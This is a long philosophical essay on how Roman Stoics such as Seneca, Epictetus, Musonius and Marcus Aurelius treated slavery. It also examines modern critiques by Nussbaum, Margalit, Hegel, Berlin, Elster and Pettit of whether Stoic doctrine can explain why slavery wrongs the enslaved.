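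Bradley does not accept Letter 47 as evidence of growing compassion. He thinks Seneca's passing remarks elsewhere are a better guide, because Seneca was not trying to make a good impression with them. In other letters Seneca mentions, without any sign of distress, a master beating a slave while going over the accounts and a slave criminal being burned alive. He treats slaves as a burden, since their owner has to feed them and they tend to run away. Bradley writes that next to such passages it is hard not to recoil in horror from Seneca's grand statements about human brotherhood. His method is good for finding out what Seneca took for granted, but less good for finding out what he would have defended if asked. In Letter 47 Seneca does condemn some of the violence that he passes over elsewhere.

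Seneca's conduct in office is harder to judge. In 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, Rome's city prefect. Custom required the execution of every slave under the same roof, and there were four hundred, including women and children. Tacitus describes a crowd protesting, a senator arguing that only terror could control such people, and Nero lining the route with soldiers so the executions could go ahead. Seneca was still one of Nero's chief advisers, but Tacitus does not record him saying anything. Seneca may have objected in private, but he did not mention the case when he wrote to Lucilius about slaves a few years later.

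### Musonius, Epictetus and Dio

Musonius Rufus, who taught Epictetus, placed some limits on what a master may demand. According to Robertson, he said that a slave may disobey an order to do something wrong, and that a slave can be a better person than his owner. He also told men not to sleep with their own slaves, though Roman society allowed this. He said a man who saw nothing wrong with it should consider how he would feel if his wife slept with one of her slaves. Musonius based this argument on self-control and fairness between husband and wife, not on the enslaved woman's wishes.

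Epictetus comes closest to challenging ownership in a short talk, *Discourses* 1.13. Somebody has asked how to eat in a way that pleases the gods. Epictetus says one way is to keep your temper when you call for warm water and the slave ignores you, brings it tepid or is not in the house. The owner asks how anyone can put up with such people. Epictetus calls him "Slave" and asks if he will not bear with his "own brother", who is also descended from Zeus. The owner objects that he has a deed of sale for his slaves and they have none for him. Epictetus tells him that he is looking towards the pit, at "these wretched laws of ours, the laws of the dead", and not at the laws of the gods.

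Baker (2024), in *The Discourses of Epictetus with Running Commentary*, takes Epictetus's reference to "the dead" to mean that property law properly applies only to things without feeling, not to persons. This reading attributes more legal theory to Epictetus than the text supports. Robertson takes "the dead" to mean mortal men, as opposed to the gods, and sees an implied criticism of slavery as a legal institution, though he grants that Epictetus does not elaborate.

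The exchange does undermine the deed of sale, which the owner offers as a complete answer and Epictetus dismisses with contempt. But the owner was using it to defend his right to lose his temper. Epictetus also says that the owner has been placed in a position above others and must not become a tyrant, which assumes that he will stay in that position. Epictetus never suggests giving it up, so the man he calls the owner's brother remains a slave who fetches his water.

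Garnsey finds it peculiar that Epictetus, a former slave, never discussed whether slavery was just. Funk gives several reasons: he was teaching the sons of slave-owners, abolition was not a realistic possibility, and he cared more about moral slavery. She adds that rich owners would not have paid to copy a book that attacked them, which could be true but cannot be tested. She also thinks he was more critical than other prominent Romans, because he often tells a story from the slave's side. But he could also be unkind about slaves. His former master once sold a cobbler named Felicio as useless. When Felicio later became the emperor's shoemaker, the master began to flatter him. Epictetus tells this as a joke against his master, but he says elsewhere that he would rather die than owe his life to Felicio and put up with his "slavish arrogance".

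One saying would change this picture if Epictetus really said it, but its origin is too uncertain to support an argument about him. It tells people not to impose on others what they avoid suffering themselves: "You avoid slavery, for instance; take care not to enslave." Robertson quotes it among the fragments attributed to Epictetus. It is not in Arrian's *Discourses* but comes from later collections of moral maxims, and modern editors doubt many of the sayings that such collections credit to him. Epictetus had an ideal opportunity to say the same thing to the man with the deed of sale, and he did not take it. The rest of the fragment is also less generous than its opening. It says that a free person would no more want slaves around him than a healthy person would want sick attendants, so its objection seems to be that slaves are unpleasant company.

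The clearest ancient argument against owning slaves in this tradition comes from Dio Chrysostom, who had studied with Musonius but was not strictly a Stoic. In the *Fifteenth Discourse*, one speaker asks how anyone comes to own a slave. People buy slaves, inherit them or raise them at home, but each method presupposes that somebody already owned the slave or the slave's mother. Every chain of ownership starts with a capture, in war or by bandits. Capture is only force and gives no valid title, so none of the later titles is valid either, just as a man can hold stolen land for many years without its becoming his.

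Robertson is certain that Dio and Diogenes Laertius drew on the same early Stoic source, and uses Dio's speech to explain why Zeno or Chrysippus called mastership bad. The two may well share a source, but "certain" is too strong, since the parallel depends on Robertson's doubtful reading of "subordination" as capture. Dio's speaker also uses the argument only to show that "slave" is the wrong name for anyone whose ancestors lost a war, and doesn't tell his audience to free anyone.

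### Marcus Aurelius and the jurists

Marcus Aurelius was the one Stoic who had the power to change the law. Noyen, quoted by Robertson, counts about sixty of his rulings on slaves and freed slaves. Most helped slaves whose owners had already promised or intended to free them. If somebody accepted a slave on condition of freeing him, Marcus insisted that he keep the condition. He wrote that it would be inhumane to delay a slave's freedom for the sake of money. When a slave confessed under torture to a crime and later proved innocent, Marcus recommended freeing him as compensation. He also punished anyone who sold or bought a slave to fight wild beasts without a court's judgment, although Funk notes that a law from the time of Tiberius or Nero already prohibited such sales.

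Marcus's biographer Anthony Birley makes the careful claim that Marcus felt deep compassion for individual slaves and did something to improve their position. Noyen went further and concluded that Marcus was aiming at the complete abolition of slavery, which is very hard to believe because Marcus also made it easier to catch runaways. He ordered governors, magistrates and police to help owners search for them, and he punished people who hid them. He also allowed searches on his own estates, which even an abolitionist who had to tolerate slavery for a while would not have needed to do.

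A passage in the *Meditations*, Marcus's private notebook, sounds more radical. He writes that a spider is proud of catching a fly, and men are proud of catching a hare, a fish, a boar or some Sarmatians, the people he was then fighting on the Danube. He then asks whether, judged by their principles, they aren't all brigands. Marcus is mocking the pride of conquerors, including his own, since he took the title Sarmaticus for his victories. Robertson reads the passage as the Stoic argument that capturing people is theft, but the same list includes the hare and the fish, and Marcus did not think that fishing was robbery.

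Roman jurists meanwhile had a rule that courts should decide doubtful cases in favor of freedom. Stagl (2023), in *Favor libertatis*, counts forty-three places where the surviving sources cite it explicitly. In one, a will says that when Titius reaches thirty, the slave Stichus is to be free and receive a farm. Titius dies young. The jurist Julian holds that Stichus still becomes free when Titius would have turned thirty, but doesn't get the farm.

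The rule about freedom seems to be older than Stoicism. Stagl notes that the jurist Gaius found a preference for freedom already in the Twelve Tables, a code from the fifth century BCE, well before Zeno was born. Historians have long argued about the Stoics' influence on the law. Funk reports that some scholars attribute the milder laws to the Stoics in government, while William Westermann pointed to practical causes such as a shrinking supply of captives.

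The most quoted legal statement about slavery comes from Florentinus, a jurist of the imperial period, who says that slavery belongs to the law of nations and makes one person subject to another's ownership "against nature". This resembles the Stoic view, but there is no evidence that he was a Stoic. He was writing an introduction to the law as it stood, and by "against nature" he did not mean that slavery was legally void, or even wrong enough to change. He defines freedom as the natural power to do what you please unless force or law prevents it, and by that definition a Stoic sage in chains would not be free.

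Historians still dispute how much such phrases mattered. Richard Gamauf regards natural law as a daydream about an imaginary past that had no effect on slave law, whereas Stagl thinks it gave jurists a basis for gradual reform. Schermaier (2023), in *The Position of Roman Slaves*, says that the jurists used *humanitas* to mean a correction to rigid old rules, and warns that modern readers tend to read an Enlightenment idea of humanity into the word.

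### How historians judge the record

Bradley says that no one in antiquity ever seriously thought to question slavery, and that Romans imagined a society without it only in a mythical golden age. In his view, a campaign for abolition could not have happened. He mentions two of Garnsey's explanations for this, that ancient economies offered no rival to slavery and that the household in which a wealthy man pursued the good life was built around it. Bradley calls Miriam Griffin's *Seneca: A Philosopher in Politics* (1976) the fundamental study of Seneca and slavery, although he does not share the view that Seneca was a humanitarian.

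Garnsey, in *Ideas of Slavery from Aristotle to Augustine*, agrees that there was no movement for abolition but denies that people therefore accepted slavery without question. In Funk's summary, he criticizes the Stoics for turning the debate from actual to metaphorical slavery, which spared the ruling class from having to justify actual slavery. Manning, in *Stoicism and Slavery in the Roman Empire*, puts more weight on Stoic theology. According to Funk, he argues that the Stoics accepted slavery because they taught people to accept providence and the social order it had produced.

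Bradley is right that no one proposed abolition, but ancient writers criticized slavery more than he allows. Alcidamas and Dio's speaker both said that slavery had no basis in nature or justice. Philo, in the same work that defends the Stoic claim about freedom, praises the Essenes, a Jewish community who kept no slaves and denounced slave-owners for breaking the law of equality. In the late fourth century the Christian bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached against owning human beings. So a Stoic could have thought owning people was wrong and refused to do it, even if he could not imagine an empire run without slaves. Seneca knew that Zeno had owned no slaves, but he owned many himself.

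Manning's explanation fits Epictetus's remark about the owner's position quite well, but it cannot be complete, because the Stoics did not think providence forbade all change. They praised men who defied emperors, and Marcus rewrote laws. Garnsey's explanation seems more convincing for the Roman Stoics, because a man who believes that the important slavery is in the soul can spend his life fighting that kind and feel that he has dealt with slavery.

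### Thomas Wentworth Higginson

A reader of Epictetus could still fight slavery. Higginson, who translated him, was a Unitarian minister in Massachusetts. In 1854 he helped lead an attack on the Boston courthouse to free Anthony Burns, who had escaped from slavery in Virginia. He was one of six men who secretly financed John Brown's raid on Harpers Ferry. During the Civil War he commanded the First South Carolina Volunteers, a Union regiment of men who had recently been slaves.

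Thomas Wentworth Higginson's translation of Epictetus came out in 1865, soon after he left the army. In the preface he says that it was natural to go from camp life to Epictetus, and especially fitting to do so from a camp of Black soldiers. He writes that their great model was Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who led the Haitian Revolution, and that Toussaint had made a favourite handbook of the work of his "fellow-slave" Epictetus.

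Higginson's life shows that a person can take Epictetus seriously and also fight slavery, by force if necessary. It does not show that Epictetus made him an abolitionist. He attacked the courthouse eleven years before he published the translation, and he also had religious and political reasons that he shared with many people who never opened the *Discourses*. Other admirers of Epictetus did not reliably come to the same conclusion. Thomas Jefferson, who owned more than six hundred people over his lifetime, told a friend in 1819 that he had sometimes thought of translating Epictetus because nobody had yet done it tolerably in English.

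## How slavery can be wrong if it does not harm the enslaved

A slave-owner who admired Epictetus, as Jefferson did, could build an excuse for himself out of Stoic premises.

1. Only vice harms a person.
2. Being enslaved does not make anyone vicious.
3. So an owner does not harm people by enslaving them.
4. What harms nobody is not wrong.
5. So enslaving people is not wrong.

No surviving Stoic text contains this argument, but its first two steps are standard Stoic doctrine, and the third follows from them. In a review for Inside Story, Janna Thompson asks why we should object to slavery if a slave can live a life of reason and virtue.

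A Stoic could try denying the second step. Covey's treatment left Douglass too dull to read or think for months, and colonial rulers have done something similar to whole populations. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, quotes the poet Aimé Césaire on millions of people "skillfully injected with fear, inferiority complexes, trepidation, servility, despair, abasement". If servility is a vice, masters who produce it harm people even in the Stoic sense. But strict Stoics say that nobody else can make us vicious. This defence also condemns an owner only for the people he corrupts, so anyone who came through slavery with her character intact would have nothing to complain about.

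### The master's own loss

Epictetus gives a different answer in *Discourses* 4.1. When his listener protests that a master can whip him, Epictetus replies that nobody can act unjustly without suffering a penalty. The penalty for putting your own slave in chains is the act itself. He explains that human beings are by nature tame animals, made for helping and cooperating with others and not for biting, kicking, imprisoning and beheading them. A man who does those things is in a bad condition, as a vine is when it grows contrary to its nature. So Socrates' judges fared badly at his trial, and Socrates did not, and Helvidius's murderer fared worse than Helvidius. Epictetus compares them to fighting cocks, because we say that a cock has done well if it wins, even with severe wounds, and badly if it loses, even without a scratch.

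On this view, enslaving people harms the master. This alone defeats the owner's argument, because his fourth step concerns acts that harm nobody, and he showed only that the enslaved are unharmed.

But a Stoic can't say that the master acts unjustly because he harms himself. That would be circular, since he harms himself by acting unjustly. So a Stoic has to reject the fourth step and say that something other than harm makes an act wrong. This is plausible enough. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary has wronged her, even if her life goes on exactly as before.

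But the emphasis on the master's loss is odd. If the whole wrong lies in what cruelty does to the cruel, the slave is only the occasion for it, and the owner is the person who most needs help. Suppose two drunken owners go out in the dark, each meaning to chain up a slave. One does so, and the other chains a bundle of sacking that he mistakes for a man. Their wills are equally cruel, so by Epictetus's reasoning they have done themselves the same damage. Yet only the first has a person to answer to, and he needs to go back and take the chains off.

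Even if Epictetus is right that the owner's character is ruined, the owner may also never notice this penalty. He can still eat well and sleep soundly, and the damage to his character does not help the enslaved man in the cellar.

Mild owners are a further difficulty. Epictetus's examples are chaining, imprisoning and killing, so his criticism does not obviously apply to an owner who does none of these but simply keeps people he could sell. To condemn such an owner, a Stoic needs an account of what the owner owes the people he owns. The early Stoics may have had one, since they apparently called mastership itself bad, but their reasons are lost.

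### What the Stoics thought they owed to exiles

A Stoic account of why slavery is wrong could begin with preferred externals such as liberty, food and an uninjured body, since much of justice concerns how people treat one another with respect to these things. Epictetus admired Diogenes the Cynic, whom pirates captured and sold. Diogenes did not regard his captivity as a misfortune, yet he scolded the pirates for feeding their captives badly.

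Stephens (2020), in *Refugees, Stoicism and cosmic Citizenship*, finds the same combination in what the Stoics wrote about exile. Emperors had expelled Seneca, Musonius and Epictetus from Rome, and all three denied that exile was an evil. Seneca argued that exile is a change of place, which is no hardship, since some people move to the most barren islands by choice. Musonius gave ten arguments in a lecture, including that exile rids a man of false friends and that its plain living had cured some exiles of gout.

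Stephens argues that the Stoics drew the opposite conclusion. Musonius ends the lecture by saying that if the authorities exile someone unjustly, the wickedness is theirs, and that their victims "deserve help, not hatred". Epictetus praises Eumaeus, the swineherd in the *Odyssey* who takes in a ragged stranger because all strangers come from Zeus. Seneca says that a wise person will help the shipwrecked, shelter the exile and give a coin to the needy, all without pity, which he considers a form of suffering that helps nobody.

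Stephens argues from the Stoic belief that all rational beings are citizens of one world. We owe help to a fellow citizen in need as a matter of justice, and we can give it without first deciding that something evil has happened to her.

Musonius's lecture doesn't entirely fit this, because he also argues that resourceful exiles lack nothing essential, and it is hard to see what help they would then need. But his remark about victims matters more here. He evidently thought that one person could wrong another without harming him, and the owner's excuse depends on denying that. Musonius also treats the victim as more than the object of someone else's vice, since the victim is the one who deserves help.

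Most of the argument carries over to slavery. Enslaved people have reason, so they are citizens of the same world, and their captors took them by force. Eumaeus was himself a slave, kidnapped as a small child and sold. Seneca came close to applying the argument to slavery. His passage about the shipwrecked and the exile adds that the wise person will order chains to be undone and release men from the gladiators' school. But he treats these as merciful acts towards particular people, not as something that everyone in chains can demand.

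A Stoic who shelters an exile is usually not the person who banished him, but an owner who feeds and comforts his slave is also the one keeping him enslaved. He is more like an emperor who sends blankets to the island where he is unjustly confining someone. The owner has to stop enslaving the man before asking how much help he owes him.

Cicero's account of justice in *On Duties* implies that slavery can be wrong even if it does not harm the enslaved in the strict Stoic sense. Lockwood (2022), in *The Partial Coherence of Cicero's De officiis*, sets out its main rules. Nobody may harm another person who has not first done wrong. "Harm" must have its everyday sense here, because in the strict Stoic sense nobody can harm another person. Nobody may benefit at someone else's expense, and Cicero insists that this protects foreigners as well as fellow citizens. He also condemns people who could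 prevent an injustice and do not, and compares them to people who desert their parents or their country. By these rules, an owner is at fault for living off his slaves, and so is a bystander who could free someone and doesn't. Cicero did not draw that conclusion, though he wanted slaves treated like hired workers.

### Nussbaum on cruelty and want

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks the Stoics' trouble lies in their doctrine and not only in their failure to apply it. In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements* (2008), she argues that they are either quietist, when they accept slavery on the grounds that the soul is always free, or inconsistent, when they also say that respect for human dignity forbids an owner to beat his slaves or use them for sex. She asks what is so bad about a beating or a rape if it touches only the body and leaves dignity whole.

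Nussbaum, in *The Cosmopolitan Tradition* (2019), extends the problem to poverty, especially in a chapter called *The Worth of Human Dignity*. Cicero treated the duty not to injure people as strict and owed to everyone, but he let people largely choose whom to help with money or goods, and when. A Stoic might justify the difference by saying that hunger doesn't harm what matters most about a person, but the same is true of whipping. Nussbaum therefore argues that if cruelty is an affront to dignity, poverty should be one too.

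Scholars of Cicero have disputed her account of him. Lockwood points out that *On Duties* does require us to help complete strangers, within a limit Cicero takes from the poet Ennius. We owe strangers whatever we can give without loss, such as water or fire, just as a man who lights someone else's lamp from his own still has as much light as before. *The Cicero of «The cosmopolitan tradition» by Martha C. Nussbaum* (2024) goes further and questions whether Cicero had a theory of two kinds of duty at all. On that reading, he was a politician advising his son to behave in a way that suited his position.

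Whatever Cicero intended, it matters a great deal to an enslaved person whether her release counts as help or as the end of an injury. If it is help, the owner does not have to free her, because Ennius's lamp illustrates a duty to give only help that leaves the giver no worse off, and he would lose a valuable worker. Freeing a favourite or two would then be generosity. If keeping her is an injury, he owes her release no matter what he loses. Roman owners generally treated manumission as a reward or a bargain, and so as something they could choose to grant or refuse.

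Nussbaum's charge of inconsistency is a little too hasty. A Stoic can condemn an owner for beating his slaves or letting them go hungry because these acts are unjust, without claiming that they damage the slaves' dignity. But he can't easily explain why the beating or the hunger matters very much to the person who suffers it. Nussbaum makes this point in *Compassion*, a chapter on the long philosophical argument over pity. She says the Stoics give generously because they think food and money are unimportant, but they also think the people they help should not care so much about such things. She calls this a fragile foundation for a commitment to providing them. Marcus Aurelius compares someone lamenting a misfortune to a child who has lost a toy, and says we should comfort the child but remember that it was only a toy. Someone who thinks of other people's freedom in that way may give it back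 to them, but is unlikely to treat doing so as urgent.

Nussbaum has some sympathy for the Stoics' motive for this position. If bad luck could reduce a person's worth, the healthy and well-born would be worth more than the sick and hungry. She sees a similar motive in feminists and disabled people today who refuse to be seen as victims, because being thought helpless is a further insult.

Nussbaum's own solution is to separate a person's worth from her use of her abilities. Worth is secure, but people need care, food and education to develop their abilities, and then room to use them. Unjust imprisonment does not reduce a good woman's worth, but it seriously harms her because it stops her from doing what she is able to do. On this view the owner's excuse fails, because Nussbaum rejects its first step, that only vice harms a person. But she has to give up the Stoic guarantee that a good person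 always has everything she needs for a good life.

A Stoic would answer that we can exercise virtue in any circumstances. This is fairly convincing for patience and courage, but much less so for being a good mother, when a woman wants to be one to a child her owner has sold.

### Whether an institution can humiliate anyone

In *Politik der Würde*, the German edition of *The Decent Society*, the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit (1996) calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. He starts from two extreme positions. According to anarchists, the mere existence of governing institutions is reason enough to feel humiliated. According to Stoics, no governing institution can give people a rational reason to feel that way. Margalit rejects both positions because he thinks institutions can humiliate people but need not.

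The disagreement with the Stoics is about whether slaves had sound reason to feel humiliated, since nobody doubts that they often did. As Lukes explains, Margalit thinks humiliation depends on whether a person has a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured, whatever she actually feels. He finds such reasons in three kinds of treatment, all of which Roman slavery involved: treating people as if they were beasts, machines or subhumans; taking away their basic control over their lives; and shutting them out of the human family.

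Margalit also distinguishes a decent society from a civilized one, in which individuals do not humiliate each other. He says communist Czechoslovakia could be called civilized but not very decent. Seneca's ideal household would be another example, since even a master who befriends his slaves can legally leave them in his will along with the cattle. The distinction explains what is wrong with a mild owner better than Epictetus does, because the law humiliates the owner's slaves however well he behaves.

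A Stoic has a good answer to part of Margalit's case. A law that puts me in the same class as cattle is no evidence that I am like cattle, and I would be foolish to think less of myself because of it. If humiliation means having good reason to think less of one's own worth, the Stoics are right that no law can inflict it. Margalit's position is much stronger if the slave has reason to conclude only that her society has cast her out, not that it was right to do so. That conclusion is true whatever she thinks of herself.

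Lukes objects that appealing to sound reasons only postpones the question when people disagree about what is humiliating, as they might over a French school's ban on headscarves. But he accepts that some cases leave no serious doubt, and slavery is surely one of them.

### Insult without loss

Nussbaum says that rape violates a woman's dignity without removing or even damaging it. If she is right, one can insult a person's worth without reducing it. A Stoic can accept this, and it gives him a better reply to the objection that his theory makes the victim incidental. When Covey bought Caroline to breed from her, he acted on the judgment that she was a thing for his use. That judgment was false because she had reason and a will. Covey damaged his own character by being wrong about her. The drunk who chained the sacking has the same vice as the drunk who chained a man, but he insulted nobody.

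This reply makes it hard to explain why slavery is so much worse than a spoken insult. Suppose a stranger shouts at a free woman that she is an animal, while a dealer buys another woman and keeps her until she dies. Both men express the same false judgment, and neither lowers the woman's worth. If the insult were the whole wrong, the two acts would be about equally bad. But the dealer's act is vastly worse because of what he takes from her, including her time, her children and any say over her own body.

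The stricter Stoics said that all wrong acts are equal, so they might have accepted the comparison, but nobody else is likely to. Nussbaum avoids the problem because her explanation of why rape violates dignity includes its effect on everything the woman could do and become.

A Stoic could count these losses too, by saying that it is more unjust to take more of the things people reasonably prefer. He would then be claiming that the losses make the dealer's treatment of her far worse without making her life go any worse. That position is consistent but hard to believe.

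### Consoling oneself and consoling a slave

Cicero describes a father who learned that his child was dead. In Nussbaum's version, he answered, "I was already aware that I had begotten a mortal." The father's answer shows self-command, or perhaps coldness. If the child's murderer had reminded the father that his child was mortal, the remark would have been just as true, but it would have been monstrous.

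The Stoic writings on exile depend on the speaker in the same way. Musonius had been an exile when he argued that exile was no evil. Seneca wrote from exile on Corsica to comfort his mother, telling her that exile is only a change of place. If the emperor Claudius, who had banished him, had written her the same thing, the argument would have been no weaker, but she would have been right to throw the letter away.

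Stoic theory can explain the moral difference between being a slave and holding one. An enslaved woman does not control whether she is a slave, so her status is one of the externals, and she may be wise to tell herself that it cannot ruin her. But her owner chooses to keep her, and that choice belongs to his will, which for a Stoic is the only thing that can be good or evil. So even if being a slave is indifferent, meaning neither good nor evil, it does not follow that holding one is. An owner who soothes his conscience by saying that slavery is no evil is applying a claim about what happens to people to something he is doing.

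A slave owner who uses this doctrine to excuse slavery is applying it to other people's losses. In *Discourses* 4.1, Epictetus includes slaves, along with land, clothes, houses and horses, among the things that nobody has the power to keep. If losing one's freedom is no evil, then losing a slave is no evil either, and a sincere Stoic should find it easier than other owners to free his slaves. An owner who accepts their loss of freedom calmly but worries about losing them as property does not really believe the doctrine.

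Epictetus gives the other side of such a conversation in the same talk, though the captives are caged birds. When the captor asks what harm captivity does them, the bird replies that it was born to fly where it likes, live in the open air and sing when it chooses: "you deprive me of all this, and say, what harm is it to you?" Epictetus sides with the bird to show how much animals want their liberty. He does not apply the reply to slave-owners, but many of his students came from homes where an enslaved person could have said the same to them.

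A fellow captive can reasonably tell an enslaved woman that slavery is no evil, and so can a free friend who is trying to raise the money for her release. The friend might say that nothing her owner does can make her worth less, and she might be glad to hear it. Her owner could say the same and even mean it, but she has good reason to be suspicious, because he gains if she believes him and stops asking to leave. He could also free her instead of comforting her. "You are worth as much as ever" is true whoever says it, but when her owner says it, he will usually also imply that she has nothing to complain of, which is false by the Stoics' own account of justice.

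## Whether inner freedom teaches submission

Critics of the Stoics say that people who believe slavery cannot touch what matters most may stop trying to escape it. The passage that best supports this charge is in *Discourses* 4.1, where Epictetus compares the body to a loaded donkey. He says we should keep it for as long as we are allowed, but if a soldier requisitions it, we should let it go without resisting or grumbling. Otherwise we will get a beating and lose the donkey anyway. He adds that our possessions are only the donkey's gear, such as its pack-saddle and barley, and that we should let them go even more readily.

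Epictetus's reason for not resisting is practical, and a villager who meets an armed man alone should probably take the advice. But that reason depends on the odds, and it doesn't give twenty villagers grounds to surrender their donkeys to one soldier. His advice not to grumble goes further, because it rules out complaints that could work. Villagers did complain to Roman governors about such seizures, and some governors issued edicts to limit them. Epictetus wants his students to lose the donkey without minding, and this part of his advice worries his critics.

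A little later he asks how people bring down a tyrant's citadel. He answers that they do it by changing their opinions, not with swords or fire, because demolishing the citadel in the city would still leave them under the tyranny of fever and of beautiful women. Once he has thrown out the tyrants inside himself, he sees no reason to attack the citadel, at least on his own account, because it does him no harm. He grants that the guards have spears and swords to use against other people, but he doesn't ask whether he should attack the citadel for those people's sake.

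### Free on the throne and in fetters

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel discusses the Stoics in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), right after his account of a master and a bondsman. The bondsman works on things for the master and begins to see his own mind in what he has shaped. Hegel presents Stoicism as the next step, in which people find their freedom in thinking, because in thought they deal only with their own concepts. He says a Stoic is free "on the throne as well as in fetters", but calls this only the notion of freedom, not "living freedom itself". He thinks Stoicism could become a general outlook only in a highly educated age of universal fear and bondage.

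One of his two complaints about it is that Stoics withdraw from life into a "stolid lifeless unconcern", giving up action as well as suffering. This doesn't describe the people Epictetus admired, or Marcus Aurelius, who spent years commanding an army on the Danube.

Hegel also complains that the Stoics cannot explain what is good. When asked, they answer that it is what is reasonable, and they have nothing definite to add. Hegel says their talk of wisdom and virtue is elevating but soon becomes wearisome, and that any real content has to come from outside. This is unfair to Epictetus, who gives very definite advice, but he usually bases that advice on a person's role. A senator should speak his mind in the senate, and a father should stay with his sick daughter. Society supplies these roles, and the role of slave too. Someone who learns his duties from his role may learn how to be a good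 slave without asking whether anyone should be one.

The Stoics could answer that everyone also has the role of a human being, which comes first in Cicero's list of four. Musonius relied on something like this when he said that a slave may disobey an order to do wrong. So the Stoics had a standard for criticizing the other roles, though they rarely used it against slavery.

A deeper disagreement is about whether anyone can be free alone. In an earlier passage of *The Phenomenology of Mind*, Hegel writes that self-consciousness exists only when another self-consciousness acknowledges it. Laitinen, in *Broader contexts of non-domination*, finds a related view in the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit, since Hegel and Pettit both think that freedom partly consists in how other people recognize us. If they are right, a slave cannot make up for his master's contempt by thinking. Epictetus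 would object that anyone who needs recognition is at the mercy of the people who can withhold it. That is true, but the need may be part of being human. The American prisoners in Hanoi, for example, began to recover when a man on the other side of the wall asked for their names.

### The inner citadel

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin compares the Stoic to a king who pulls in his frontiers because they are too long to defend. A tyrant can threaten my property, my liberty and the people I love, but if I stop caring about them, he has nothing left to threaten me with. Berlin calls this "a strategic retreat into an inner citadel" and thinks it is like curing a wounded leg by cutting it off.

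Marcus Aurelius described a mind free from passion as a citadel where one can take refuge. For Epictetus the citadel belongs to the tyrant, but his training looks much like Berlin's shrinking frontier. He tells students to practise detachment every day, starting with a clay pot or a cup. They should then move on to a tunic, a little dog, a horse and a piece of land, and finally to their own bodies, children, wives and brothers, until nothing hurts when someone tears it away.

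Berlin's main argument is that freedom can't just mean being able to do what I wish. If it did, I could free myself by wishing for less, and a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to wish only for the life he has designed for them. Berlin says they would feel free, as Epictetus feels freer than his master, but the tyrant would have created the opposite of political freedom. Berlin grants that self-denial can give people integrity and strength, but he doubts that it makes them any freer. If I lock myself in my house to escape an enemy, I may be freer than if he had captured me, but I am hardly freer than if I had beaten him. Taken to its conclusion, self-denial would end in suicide, because a living person always has something left to lose.

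The comparison with amputation overlooks a distinction the Stoics drew. When Epictetus warns his students against desiring externals, he means pursuing them as goods without which life would go badly. A Stoic may still prefer them and work hard to get them. An enslaved Stoic could therefore plan an escape and attempt it. If he were caught, he would try not to conclude that his life was ruined. He is like someone who takes a wounded leg to the doctor but has decided that he can live well even if it never heals.

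This distinction is less useful against the conditioning tyrant. Epictetus could say that the tyrant's subjects are not free, because they have learned to value his approval, which is an external. But suppose the tyrant were wiser and brought them up to be perfect Stoics. Epictetus would have to call them free, even though the tyrant could imprison any of them whenever he liked. Berlin is right that they lack something, but Epictetus cannot say what it is, because of how he uses "free".

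### Sour grapes

Berlin calls the Stoic retreat a sublime form of "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people want only what they have learned to expect. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, because the fox no longer wants them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. An owner whose slaves had never known another life might truthfully report that they wanted nothing more.

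Elster distinguishes the Stoics from the fox. The fox changes his mind without noticing, because it is uncomfortable to go on wanting what he can't have. In what Elster calls character planning, a person decides that she would be better off without a desire and sets out to lose it. He gives Stoic and Buddhist training as examples. Epictetus's exercises with the pot and the cup are deliberate, and a student who had done them could say what he had stopped wanting and why.

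A Stoic fox, unlike the one in the fable, would admit that the grapes were sweet and jump for them, but he would deny that a fox needs grapes to live well. He might be wrong about what foxes need, but he would not be deceiving himself about the grapes. Stoicism also appealed to people who could get what they wanted. As emperor, Marcus Aurelius had more within his reach than almost anyone alive, and he still wrote that none of it was good in itself.

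Still, Elster observes that people who adapt unconsciously tend to belittle what they can't have, while people who deliberately shape their characters tend to place more value on what they can have. Epictetus does a good deal of belittling, as when he calls a seat in the senate the most splendid slavery of all. He had been a slave, and we can no longer find out how much of his philosophy began as a way to make that bearable.

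Even a fully deliberate choice may do little to show whether the arrangement is fair. An enslaved woman might decide to stop wanting freedom because she has considered every way of getting it and found them all closed. Her decision would be reasonable, and she wouldn't be fooling herself. But her owner closed those ways, so he can't cite her calm as evidence that she has lost nothing.

### Bad luck and necessity

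The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that most Greeks thought slavery was necessary, without thinking it was just. They couldn't imagine living as they did without it, and they saw being enslaved as a prime example of terrible luck. Aristotle was unusual in trying to justify slavery, and Williams thinks that defending it was worse than merely accepting it. He adds that modern people treat some of their own injustices the way most Greeks treated slavery.

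The Stoic doctrine had a drawback compared with the ordinary Greek view. A person who thought enslavement was a catastrophe could at least see what slaves had lost. A Stoic would correct him and say that nothing truly bad had happened to the slaves.

Williams's account also makes it harder to blame the Stoics for much actual submission. Athenians watched Euripides' tragedies about the enslaved women of Troy and still kept slaves. Neither they nor their slaves needed a philosopher to persuade them that slavery would continue, since they had never seen a society without it. There is also little sign that many slaves learned Stoicism. Epictetus did, but he went on to teach mostly the sons of slave-owners. So the critics have a stronger case that the doctrine could make its believers submissive than that it had this effect in Rome.

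### The kindly master

Pettit supplies the word for what the conditioned Stoics lack. In the definition that Dorothea Gädeke quotes in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, one person has dominating power over another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. He has the capacity to interfere.
2. He can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. He can do so in certain choices that the other person is in a position to make.

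Power is "arbitrary" here when nothing reliably checks it, however its holder behaves. Interference can mean removing an option, penalizing it or lying about it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) adds that domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as managing your own affairs, moving house or associating with other people.

None of these conditions requires the powerful person to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with a master who means well and mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom is just the absence of interference, these slaves are fairly free, and one who learned to stay on the master's good side would become freer over time. On Pettit's view, such a slave becomes better off but no freer, because he still does everything by the master's permission. Making the master kinder would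 not free him either, because the master would still have the same power over him. Douglass similarly wrote that he hated slavery itself and not merely its "incidents".

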